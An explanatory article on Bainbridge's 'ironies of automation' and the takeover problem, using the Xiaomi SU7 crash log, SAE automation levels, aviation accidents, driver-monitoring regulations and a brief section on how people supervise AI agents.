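# Ironies of automation and the takeover problem in supervised driving, flying and AI agents

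## Supervising automation and taking over from it: the basics

Supervising automation means watching a machine do a task and stepping in when it can't. Airline pilots have worked this way for decades. Many drivers now do it on motorways, and programmers and office workers have begun to do it with AI software that carries out whole tasks. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this arrangement leaves people the hardest part of the job and prepares them badly for it. Much depends on the short period when control passes from the machine to the person. A car crash in eastern China shows the stages of that handover unusually clearly because the manufacturer published the car's log.

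### One takeover, second by second

On the night of 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, was heading down an expressway in Anhui province. A driver-assistance feature called Navigate on Autopilot was handling speed and steering. Roadworks ahead sent traffic across into the opposite carriageway, behind barriers. Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, gives the company's log:

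- 22:27:17. The feature comes on, at 116 km/h.
- 22:28:17. The car issues a mild distraction alert.
- 22:36:48. A message tells the driver to hold the steering wheel.
- 22:44:24. The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow.
- 22:44:25. The driver takes control, turning the wheel 22 degrees left and pressing the brake pedal to 31%.
- 22:44:26. The wheel is about one degree to the right, the brake pedal at 38%.
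- Between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28. The car hits a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h.

All three people in the car died. The log data are preliminary and come from Xiaomi, and the car's owner, whose fiancée was among the dead, told a Chinese newspaper that he was sceptical of the company's statement. More than a year later, Huxiu's *卖车时叫“智能驾驶”，出事后为什么只剩“辅助驾驶”？* (2026), an article about how Chinese carmakers name these features, still left cause and blame to the official investigation. The log is useful here for the order of events, whoever turns out to be at fault.

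A **takeover** is the moment a person assumes control from an automated system, whether or not the system has signalled for it. In the SU7 log, this happens at 22:44:25. A **takeover request** is a signal to the person to resume control. The SU7's last alert was close to one, but its wording only named an obstacle. The message eight minutes earlier was just a reminder to hold the wheel while the car went on steering. In a **handback**, the machine starts the transition by giving up control and leaving the task to the person. The log contains no sign of a handback, and the car was already slowing itself when the driver stepped in.

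The **time budget** is the time from the takeover request, or from when the hazard becomes visible, until the system reaches its limit or a collision occurs. This driver had two to four seconds from the alert. At 116 km/h a car travels 32 metres per second, so that left roughly 65 to 130 metres of road. Chinese government guidelines from September 2024 suggested at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control, according to TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025).

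**Takeover time** runs from the request or hazard to the person's first control action. In the SU7 crash it was about one second, though the log records only whole seconds. Some researchers stop timing when the hands return to the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of takeover research, uses the first deliberate input, which experimenters usually define as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10%. The SU7's driver exceeded both thresholds in the first logged action. The review also treats takeover time as the lower limit of a sufficient time budget. The crash shows why it can only be a lower limit, since the driver reacted well within the budget and still hit the barrier.

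**Takeover quality** is how safe and well chosen the person's actions are after resuming control. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that hard braking usually takes about 60% of pedal pressure, roughly twice what the driver applied, and quotes an engineer who calls a sudden steering movement at that speed extremely dangerous. The log doesn't show whether full braking would have saved the three people, because a car at that speed needs roughly 60 metres of dry road to stop and the barrier was somewhere between 30 and 90 metres ahead at the moment of the takeover. The effects of poor takeover quality and a short budget are hard to separate after the fact, which is one reason researchers stage takeovers in simulators, where they can set the budget themselves.

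### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

The industry's standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering society SAE International. The taxonomy sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the ones that matter for takeovers. They can be told apart by who or what watches the road while the automation is on, and by who or what serves as the **fallback**, which must bring the task to safety when the automation cannot continue.

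| Level | SAE's name | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The driver, throughout | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | The person in the driver's seat, on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system | The system |

**Level 2** automation steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. The SU7's feature was Level 2; TechNode reports that every driver-assistance system then on sale in China was Level 2 or lower. UN Regulation 171, which covers such systems, leaves responsibility with the driver. A system that allows hands-free driving can still be Level 2. Ford's BlueCruise allows it on certain mapped motorways, but the driver still has to spot every hazard and every failure of the automation.

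Because safety at Level 2 depends on the driver's attention, carmakers fit a **driver monitoring system**, which uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive and issues alerts if not. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which covers two BlueCruise crashes, describes Ford's system. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, a warning appears on the instrument panel, with a chime unless the driver is already looking at the panel. If the driver still doesn't look at the road, the alerts escalate to a continuous sound and a vibration, and eventually the car brakes to a crawl or a stop. A look at the road as short as 0.2 seconds resets the five-second timer.

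**Level 3** automation lets the driver stop watching but requires them to take over when requested. In an example from FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, a car driving itself in a motorway jam meets emergency crews diverting traffic to an exit. The car issues a takeover request, and the person in the driver's seat becomes the driver and steers off the motorway by hand. Another entry, *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), adds that this person must also respond to an evident vehicle failure, so they may not sleep even at Level 3.

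The person in that example may have been reading and does not know what is in the next lane. Someone who lacks a current picture of the process because they have not been controlling it is usually called **out of the loop**. A Level 3 driver is allowed to be out of the loop but has to get back in before the time budget runs out, whereas a Level 2 driver is supposed to stay in the loop at all times.

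Regulators also require safeguards in case that driver does not respond. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision. The text reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service, requires the system to be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. It also requires any film or game on the car's own screens to cut out when the request appears. China's new standard for Level 3 and 4 vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 30 July 2026, similarly requires an automatic manoeuvre when the person fails to take over. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. Such a **minimal-risk manoeuvre** is an automatic action, such as a controlled stop, that needs no human response. It can still be dangerous. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the joint edition of the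 SAE standard, mentions stopping in lane as one last resort at Level 3, and a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard.

At Level 4 the car relies on the automatic manoeuvre, and no one inside has to be ready to take over. The ISO/SAE text gives the example of a vehicle that drives itself, fallback included, inside a fixed area of a city centre, roughly as a robotaxi does. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), amendments adopted with them allow for vehicles without traditional driver controls. People can still be involved remotely. *Automated Driving Roles*, a comparison of the terms in different countries' laws, describes remote assistants who give a stuck vehicle information or advice but neither drive it nor act as its fallback.

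A level of driving automation describes the role that the design gives a person. SAE International states explicitly that a driver who neglects to watch the road is still the driver, so a Level 2 car does not become a Level 4 car when its driver falls asleep.

### What automation does in a cockpit

Aviation has no such ladder of levels. An airliner carries several automatic systems that the crew can use together or separately.

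The *autopilot* moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, altitude or rate of climb that the pilots have selected, or to follow a whole route that they have typed into the flight computer. It can also land some aircraft at suitably equipped airports. The *autothrottle*, which Airbus calls autothrust, adjusts engine power, usually to hold a chosen speed. Each system has several modes, which are settings that determine which target it follows, and a small display shows the crew which modes are active. An autopilot does not check whether a target is sensible, so if the pilots select the wrong altitude, it will fly to that altitude.

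*Flight-envelope protection* helps keep an aircraft within its envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely. On many modern airliners the pilots' controls send their signals through computers, which can block or resist a command that would take the aircraft outside the envelope, for example by raising the nose so far that the wings stop producing enough lift (a stall). The protection works even while a pilot is flying by hand, so "flying manually" in such an aircraft still involves a good deal of automation. Some of the protection may drop out if sensor readings fail or disagree.

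The crew does the rest. Pilots almost always take off by hand and usually land by hand. In between, one pilot is responsible for the flight path while the other monitors it, and together they programme the route, choose the modes, talk to air traffic control, and keep checking the weather and fuel. They are also the fallback for the whole flight. When an autopilot meets conditions it cannot handle, it disconnects, normally with a loud warning, and somebody has to fly the aircraft at once, which is a handback in the strict sense. At cruising height the crew usually has more time to sort things out than a driver heading for a concrete barrier, but their instruments may be much more confusing.

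### AI agents and their supervisors

An **AI agent** is a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. It does this by using software tools, such as a web browser, an email account, or a program that runs commands on a computer. For example, a coding agent given a bug report searches the project's files for the likely cause, edits some of them, runs the project's tests, reads the error messages, edits again, and eventually presents a finished change. An ordinary chatbot would suggest a fix and leave the programmer to try it.

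People supervise AI agents at three points in the work. They can have the agent pause for approval before certain steps, such as deleting a folder or sending an email. They can watch its steps live on a screen and interrupt when something looks wrong. Or they can leave it alone and review the finished work. Many people combine these, requiring approval for anything destructive and reviewing everything else at the end.

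How well the driving vocabulary fits AI agents depends on whether the supervisor watches the agent live, approves its actions or reviews its work afterward. Watching live is close to Level 2, except that an agent may produce text faster than anyone can read it. Approval has no equivalent in driving, because the agent waits for an answer. There is no time budget, although a person handling dozens of requests in a morning may still feel rushed. In review, the work and any damage are already done, so what the supervisor can still do depends on whether the agent's actions are reversible. Agents also involve takeovers, as when a programmer stops the agent and fixes a bug by hand, and handbacks, as when an agent gives up halfway and the programmer has to reconstruct what it did.

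The other big difference is that an agent's errors can go unnoticed. When a car fails to detect a barrier, the mistake becomes obvious within seconds, but an agent's code change can pass every test and still give wrong answers in a case that no test covers. This is a **silent failure**, an error that triggers no alarm, failed check or other outward sign, so a supervisor will find it only by looking for it.

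### Not noticing, not understanding, not acting well

A supervisor can fail to notice a problem, notice it but not understand it, or understand it but still be unable to act well. These failures call for different remedies. A louder alarm may help a driver who is looking at a screen, but it does little for a pilot who has heard the alarm and is out of practice at flying by hand. Later sections test each type of failure against the evidence.

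One crash in the NTSB report is a plain case of a driver not noticing a hazard. In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph (120 km/h) and killed the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, and otherwise looked mostly at the central screen. Each look away was much shorter than five seconds, so the monitoring system classed the driver as attentive and gave no alert. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the driver never took over. Lapses like this are often called **complacency**, which means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. By this definition, someone who looks only occasionally at a machine that almost never fails, where little is at stake, need not be complacent.

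The same Ford shows how a supervisor might notice a hazard without understanding what the automation will do. Above 65 mph, its cruise control is designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because braking for every sign and bridge that resembled a stopped car would create other dangers. The owner's manual does not state this explicitly. A driver who had looked up and seen the Honda could reasonably have expected the Ford to brake, and waited. Pilots can similarly mistake which mode the autopilot is in, and a reviewer may read every line of code an agent wrote without understanding why it is there.

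The SU7's driver seems to have struggled to act well, turning the wheel sharply but pressing the brake only partway. Lack of time may explain all of this. In other cases, the person has enough time but lacks the skill because the machine has been doing the work for years. For example, a programmer who can see that an agent's code is wrong may no longer be able to write a correct version quickly.

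## Bainbridge's argument of 1983

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem and is only five pages long. It is mainly about process plants, where an operator in a control room keeps temperatures, pressures and flows at the right levels, but it takes some examples from airliner cockpits. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people would expect. Engineers automated plants partly to eliminate the problems with human operators, but she thought they often made those problems bigger.

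She did not number her steps, and some have much better evidence behind them than others. With P for a premise and C for a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

| | Step | Standing in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Designers who distrust operators automate what they can and leave people the rest. | Empirical, no data |
| P2 | The rest comes down to watching the automation and taking over when it fails. | Conceptual |
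| P3 | Manual skill fades without use. | Empirical, thin |
| P4 | People gain and keep a working knowledge of the process only by using it. | Empirical, thin |
| P5 | A picture of what the process is doing now takes time to build. | Empirical, some observation |
| P6 | Takeovers come when something is wrong, so they demand more skill than ordinary control. | Conceptual |
| C1 | The person who takes over is likely to be less able than the situation demands. | From P3 to P6 |
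| P7 | Attention to a display on which little happens fails within about half an hour. | Empirical, laboratory studies |
| P8 | Automatic control can hide a growing fault. | Conceptual, from how controllers work |
| C2 | Human monitors will miss rare faults unless an alarm catches them. | From P7 and P8 |
| C3 | Automation leaves people a job that only someone actively controlling the process could do. | From C1 and C2 |
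| P9 | A computer that replaces inadequate human judgement decides faster, and on more information, than a person can. | Conceptual |
| C4 | No one can check such a computer's decisions in real time. | From P9 |
| C5 | The most successful automation may need the most operator training. | From P3, P4 and the rarity of takeovers |

### What the designer leaves behind

Designers who see operators as unreliable and inefficient try to remove them. Bainbridge argues that designers make mistakes too, and that these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. Operators are also left with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, an arbitrary set that they often get little support in doing.

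Bainbridge had no figures for this. She reports that people who had collected data on design errors were reluctant to publish it, because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and people may disagree about where an error came from. Little data is needed to support P1, because if designers automate everything they can, what remains is by definition what they couldn't automate. The empirical question is how many designers work that way.

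Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, point to an assumption that Bainbridge never addressed explicitly. They call it the substitution principle, the common belief that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. They accept this only where the parts of a system don't interact. Most of Bainbridge's argument describes ways the principle fails in a control room.

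### Taking over when something is wrong

Bainbridge starts with manual skill. Researchers had compared experienced and inexperienced operators as they moved a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made very few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new value, but with inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. An expert knows beforehand how far to move a control and when, whereas a beginner has to make a change and wait to see the effect.

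These skills deteriorate without use, she writes, and the fine judgement of amount and timing declines most. So a once-skilled operator may control the plant like a beginner after a long time watching a machine do the job. They will also struggle to interpret the instruments, because a swinging needle could mean a fault in the plant or just a clumsy correction a moment ago. Every further correction adds to the workload.

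The studies she cites compare experts with beginners rather than following experts through years of disuse, and she gives no source for the decay itself (P3). Aviation had a little evidence, which Wiener and Curry reported in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), a NASA report that she cites on other points. They knew of no accident or incident in which anyone had named lost flying skill as a factor, but they had accounts from people who trained pilots. Copilots on highly automated wide-body jets were being promoted to captain on simpler aircraft, and trainers noticed that pilots who relied heavily on automation had lost some of their skill. One airline had doubled the en-route training time for first officers who went back to the Boeing 707 after as little as eight or nine months on the automated L-1011, although its training manager complained of "inactivity or complacency" rather than clumsy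 flying. Wiener and Curry's unanswered questions included how fast manual skills fade and how much practice prevents it, some of which researchers have since measured.

To take over, the operator also has to work out what has gone wrong, which requires understanding the process. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Her example is a school subject that you passed an exam in and have not thought about since. She adds that people acquire the knowledge by applying it and seeing how well it worked, so classroom theory without practical exercises is mostly not retained. Both claims are plausible, but she cites no study of plant operators who had lost their knowledge in this way.

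P3 and P4 together raise a worry about the next generation of operators. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had previously run plants by hand, and Bainbridge reports "some concern" that the new systems depended on their skills, which later operators would not have. She offers no data, and there could hardly have been much, since most of those later operators had not yet started. If she is right, a good safety record in the early years of automation is weak evidence about safety in later years.

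Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge calls this knowledge *working storage*, and she had published earlier work on what it contains. It consists mainly of predictions and decisions that will be useful later, rather than raw readings. For instance, the operator may know that a tank will be full in ten minutes, so the inflow needs cutting in eight. Operators build up this knowledge while controlling the process, so someone who takes over without it is out of the loop and must either act on very little information or spend time checking and thinking. Her evidence for how long it takes to build is that operators of manual plants would sometimes come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. This is useful evidence about industrial plants, but it doesn't show how long a driver on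 a motorway would need.

The remaining premise, P6, is nearly true by definition. A takeover usually means that something is wrong, so the operator has to do unusual things and ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. This holds for emergencies but not for routine takeovers, such as when a driver resumes control at a planned exit.

Strauch's 2018 tribute to Bainbridge, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, describes an accident on the cruise ship *Crown Princess* that at first seems to illustrate C1 perfectly. The captain and the staff captain had given the ship's automatic navigation system the wrong setting for the state of the sea. When the ship began to wander, they raised the limit on its steering to silence the alarms. Then they handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. The turns grew within minutes. The second mate switched to manual steering and made them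 worse, swinging the ship further each time. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

Strauch, who took part in the official investigation, sees in the accident almost exactly the oscillation Bainbridge predicted. But the accident supports P5 much better than P3. The second mate did not know about the settings, and nothing in the account suggests that years of automation had weakened the mate's steering skills. The two captains didn't understand the cause of the turns either, but they ran back and steadied the ship, so a person can sometimes stabilise a process without being able to explain it.

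### Watching for rare faults

Bainbridge also thinks that operators cannot be relied on just to watch the plant and call a supervisor if anything looks wrong. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she states that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. She concludes that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that automatic alarms have to do it.

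P7 has the best experimental support of all Bainbridge's premises, but the laboratory tasks differ considerably from work in a control room. Wiener and Curry point out that vigilance research dealt mainly with perception, such as detecting a light, whereas a pilot checking the fuel has to reason. An aircraft that has 100 miles to go at 200 miles an hour and burns 100 gallons an hour needs 50 gallons, so it won't arrive if it has only 40 left. Wiener and Curry left open whether this kind of monitoring also gets worse over time, and later experiments examined the question.

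Somebody has to notice when the alarm system itself fails. Bainbridge does not expect the operator to, because people stop checking equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She gives no source for this, though much of the later work on complacency concerns it. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also need to know how the process should behave, which is hard when, for example, a batch of chemicals has to follow a particular temperature curve over several hours. A supervisor called in to help may be just as out of practice as the operator.

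That last remark fits the 2010 oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms went off almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada. Strauch recounts that for more than 17 hours the operators attributed them to a gap in the column of oil, which can form where a pipeline rises and falls with the ground. They twice ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, which pushed more oil out through the break. They called in supervisors, who agreed with the wrong diagnosis. The alarms got the operators' attention but did not solve the problem of knowledge (P4).

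Bainbridge also doubted that anyone would want the job. She writes that watching a machine is very boring but carries great responsibility, and gives people no chance to acquire the skills that the responsibility requires. She knew of one automated plant where the night operators went back to manual control unless managers were there. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that some operators valued being in control for its own sake.

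### Faults that the automation hides

An automatic controller compares a reading with a target and corrects any difference. Suppose a pipe slowly clogs. The controller gradually opens a valve to compensate, so the flow and the operator's reading stay normal until the valve is fully open. Then the flow drops, and the operator faces a serious fault that seems to have arisen suddenly. Bainbridge calls this "camouflage". She cites no case of it, but it follows from how such a controller works, and only its frequency is in doubt.

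Strauch describes an unusually clear case of an autopilot masking the effect of a fault on an aircraft's course. A Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The uneven thrust pushed the nose to one side, and the autopilot held the course with increasing correction. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the aircraft fell into a steep spiral dive. The pilots regained control only after the forces of the dive had pulled out the landing gear, which slowed the aircraft. Better monitoring could still have caught the fault, and investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring the flight instruments properly. Pilots learn to disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand after losing an engine, and the investigators thought that doing so promptly would probably have prevented the accident.

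Bainbridge argues that automatic systems should "fail obviously". Engineers at the time often listed graceful degradation, or declining gradually instead of stopping, as an advantage of people over machines. She warns against building it into computers because a gradual failure is hard to spot. Wiener and Curry give two examples. A Boeing 707 over the Atlantic lost 30,000 feet after its autopilot disengaged without the crew noticing. In 1972, the crew of an L-1011 near Miami were busy with a faulty indicator light when their autopilot disengaged. They descended slowly into the ground, although an altitude chime had sounded.

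Even an obvious failure can alert the operator too late. An audible alert sounded when the 747SP's autopilot disconnected, but by then the autopilot could not correct any further. Bainbridge's further suggestion, that the automation should also monitor the variables it controls for unusual movements, suits this case better. An alarm for a valve that is nearly fully open, or for an autopilot that is steering unusually hard, would warn the operator while the machine still had the process under control.

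### Checking a computer that decides better

Bainbridge separately argues that monitoring fails even if the operator is perfectly alert and in full practice, and she calls the monitor's task "impossible". If engineers can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply more accurate criteria. A person therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at a more general level whether the decision looks acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for this task, there is no good reason to prefer the person's opinion when the two disagree.

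This is the most purely conceptual part of the paper, and it proves a little less than it seems to. People can often check a result that they couldn't have produced. A driver can't reproduce the calculations that keep a car in its lane, but can see when it is heading for a barrier. The argument works where the person has no independent way to judge a decision, because a bad one looks much like a good one until the damage is done. It also depends on the check having to happen "in real time", and someone who reviews an AI agent's finished work may have hours.

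Bainbridge says that if people must follow the details, the computer has to use methods and criteria they can understand, at a speed they can keep up with, even when another way would be technically more efficient. The plant would then lose some of the benefit of using a computer.

### Her remedies and their conditions

Bainbridge did not think one remedy would suit every plant. For a sudden failure, her advice depends mostly on how quickly it develops and what it costs to stop:

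- Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down.
- Where the process can run on safely for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.
- Where a failure develops within seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.
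- Where there is a little more time, operators can rely on overlearned responses, which are actions they have practised so heavily that they need almost no thought.

Bainbridge's advice on very fast failures favours human control less than her reputation might suggest. She says that even an operator with a full and current picture of the process would be no use in such failures. Overlearned responses require operators to practise frequently on a realistic simulator, and trainers to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If an emergency requires more actions than a person has time for, the system must perform some of them automatically. An aircraft in flight has no easy way of stopping, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it.

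Bainbridge suggests that operators run the process by hand for a short part of every shift to preserve their skill. If managers find that idea "laughable", she says, they must provide simulator practice instead. Not all airlines have followed this advice. Strauch reports that the airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

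A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but training fast and accurate reactions takes a realistic one. Still pictures of a control panel are enough to teach operators to recognize some faults. Others show up only as changes over time, so teaching them takes a dynamic simulation. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wants trainers to teach general strategies and have people practice solving problems with the information they have. Written procedures can't cover unforeseen faults either, and she finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. The Michigan pipeline's controllers had trained on simulators, but according to Strauch the exercises had become routine and did not prepare them for the real rupture.

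The last part of her paper considers the reverse arrangement, in which the person is in control and the computer helps. She is interested in this but sees drawbacks. People tend to be slower when they follow computer advice than when they work out the actions themselves, and they get less practice. If the operator merely carries out the computer's instructions, the computer might as well act directly. Checks for human error should usually be based on the effects of an action, so that people can still work in different ways. Displays designed for normal operation may hide the first signs of something abnormal. She also wonders whether a display can be too good, since people remember information better when they have had to think about it.

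Computers can also take over some tasks when the operator is busy. The experiments Bainbridge cites had mixed results. In one pair of comparisons, people controlling a single thing did better by hand, but people in a complex simulated cockpit did better with an autopilot. She tentatively concludes that help is most useful when the workload is high. The person also needs to know which tasks the computer is doing, and how, or the two will get in each other's way like a badly organised team.

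Her claim about successful systems (C5) comes from her discussion of training. Frequent alarms give operators regular practice in thinking about the process and controlling it. When a system rarely needs them, they get almost no practice on the job and have to get it elsewhere. "Perhaps the final irony", she writes, is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. The claim is tentative, and she had no comparison of training needs across more and less reliable plants. Wiener and Curry suspected instead that moderate reliability might be the most treacherous, because the system seems highly reliable but still fails.

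### Later assessments

Strauch concludes that the ironies remain unresolved and will probably stay so as long as automation is imperfect and the public wants people on hand to deal with its failures. Strauch also notes that serious accidents have become rarer. In the early 1980s the United States could expect two or three major airline accidents a year. When Strauch was writing, the country's most recent fatal crash of a commercial jet was at San Francisco in 2013. Strauch credits better equipment, training and procedures, and some of that equipment, such as terrain warning systems, is itself automation. This improvement doesn't contradict Bainbridge, who never claimed that automation made things more dangerous overall. Her argument concerns the failures that remain and the people who have to deal with them.

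Strauch adds a case that may not fit P3's assumption that the operator was once good at the job. In 1994 a Jetstream 41, a small turboprop airliner, crashed on its approach to Columbus, Ohio. Its captain had failed two flight examinations before passing each on the second attempt, and usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches. The autopilot did not control speed. On the night of the crash it held the flight path accurately while the captain let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled. Automation can apparently conceal a weak operator as well as a developing fault, so poor flying after a takeover does not by itself prove that a skill has faded.

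Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded, much as Strauch did, that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. They found a new one in cloud computing, where cheap computing power lets developers bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems. They still want highly skilled and well-practised people as the last line of defence. But they concede that they could not determine precisely how widespread the problems are, because they relied on published or reported cases. The accidents Strauch studied are good evidence that the problems Bainbridge described occur, but they have the same limitation, because investigators seldom write reports about takeovers that went well.

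## Three answers: keep the supervisor ready, remove the human fallback, or leave the human in control

Bainbridge matched her remedies to how fast a failure develops and what it costs to stop, which left room for designers to disagree. Some want to keep a person supervising the machine and enforce that person's readiness to take over. Others want a machine that can reach a safe state without anyone having to respond in time. A smaller group would have the person do the task and the machine intervene only when the person lapses. The three are easiest to compare in cars, where regulators have written detailed rules for the first two.

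### Keeping the supervisor ready

One argument for a human supervisor is that pilots handle failures that never become accidents. Accident reports leave these out, which makes pilots look worse than they are. In 2013 PARC/CAST, a US working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots, published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a large review of how crews use cockpit automation. For part of the review, observers sat in the cockpit on ordinary flights and noted what went wrong. Crews had to manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights.

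That figure covers malfunctions of every kind, many of them minor, and it doesn't show how many would have ended badly without a pilot. But even a small share would matter. Suppose that only one malfunction in 10,000 would destroy the aircraft if nobody stepped in. Ten million flights would bring two million malfunctions, and pilots would prevent 200 crashes. A machine that replaces the pilot has to handle those cases too, including the ones that no engineer thought of. The working group also found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation and may be reluctant to intervene.

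An airliner has two trained professionals who check each other. A driver using Level 2 automation is usually alone and has had no special training, so people who want to keep the driver as supervisor rely on the car to enforce attention. A camera-based driver monitoring system does this roughly as follows:

1. A camera facing the driver films the face, and software locates the head and eyes.
2. The software estimates where the driver is looking. It needs to track both head and eyes because people look away in two ways, which Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) calls "owl" and "lizard" movements. An owl turns its head. A lizard keeps its face forward and moves its eyes, as a driver does when glancing down at a phone.
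3. The software sorts the gaze into areas that matter for driving at that moment, such as the road or a mirror, and areas that don't.
4. A timer starts when the gaze leaves the relevant areas.
5. If the driver looks back, the software decides whether the look was long enough to count as a return to the task. If so, the timer resets.
6. If the timer runs out, the car issues an alert, then stronger alerts, and finally stops itself.

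Steps 4 and 5 involve awkward choices. A short timer annoys drivers who are checking a junction, and a long one lets the car travel a long way with nobody watching. If a very brief look resets the timer, a driver can satisfy the system without taking anything in, as the Ford driver in San Antonio apparently did.

The legal minimum in many countries comes from UNECE, the UN economic commission whose forum writes international vehicle rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires Level 2 cars to monitor both the hands and the eyes. A look at the instrument panel does not count as watching the road, and a look back at the road must last at least 0.2 seconds to count as a return. In the original text, the latest permitted times for a driver who looks away and never looks back add up like this:

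| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Show a request to look at the road, with a sound or vibration unless the driver has certainly seen it | 170 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, always with a sound or vibration | 270 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, immediately | 430 m |
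| 18 seconds | Begin an automatic stop | 600 m |

Manufacturers may speed up the stages or skip some. They must lock the feature for the rest of the drive if a driver's inattention triggers more than one automatic stop. The regulation also requires them to have a strategy for repeated short glances but lets them choose the numbers.

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their European safety ratings, does set a number. It cannot ban a car, but carmakers want its stars. Under its July 2026 protocol, driver monitoring is worth 25 of the 30 points for driver engagement, and a car has to recognise several states to earn them all:

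- a single look away from the road lasting three to four seconds
- glances away that add up to ten seconds within any 30 seconds
- phone use, including a phone held high on the steering wheel or in front of the windscreen
- drowsiness, and impairment by alcohol or drugs
- sleep, which means closed eyes for three seconds or more, and "microsleeps" of one to two seconds
- an unresponsive driver, who does not look back within three seconds of a warning or whose eyes stay closed for six.

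The rule on accumulated glances matters most for Level 2. Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at a phone for two seconds and then at the road for one. No single look is long enough to trigger a three-second or five-second timer, but after 14 seconds the driver has spent ten of them looking at the phone, and the Euro NCAP rule calls for a warning. In April 2026, after the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) asked US regulators to make this change compulsory. It also wants monitoring systems to distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it. In a separate recommendation, the board asked the US transport department for guidelines that would limit Level 2 systems to speeds they can handle.

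Euro NCAP also wants the system to work for people of different ages and skin tones, by day and by night, and through a face mask or ordinary sunglasses. Very dark sunglasses may stop it working, but the car must then tell the driver. The system must be on at the start of every journey, and a single quick press of a button must not turn it off. Cars with assisted driving need at least half marks in a separate assessment of that feature to score any points for monitoring.

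The regulation itself contains the strongest objection to this approach. UNECE writes that "the better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it, and the less the driver will supervise it over time. It also acknowledges in the introduction that monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged. The camera therefore enforces visible signs of attention, which usually accompany readiness, but a bored driver can stare straight ahead and pass every check.

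*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a statement from the campaign group European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), makes this its main argument against newer amendments to Regulation 171. The amendments allow a Level 2 car to overtake without asking the driver, whose hands can be off the wheel on motorways but must be on it elsewhere, including in towns. The main safeguard is that the driver keeps looking ahead. ETSC expects drivers to become less attentive as the car does more, while remaining legally responsible for everything it does.

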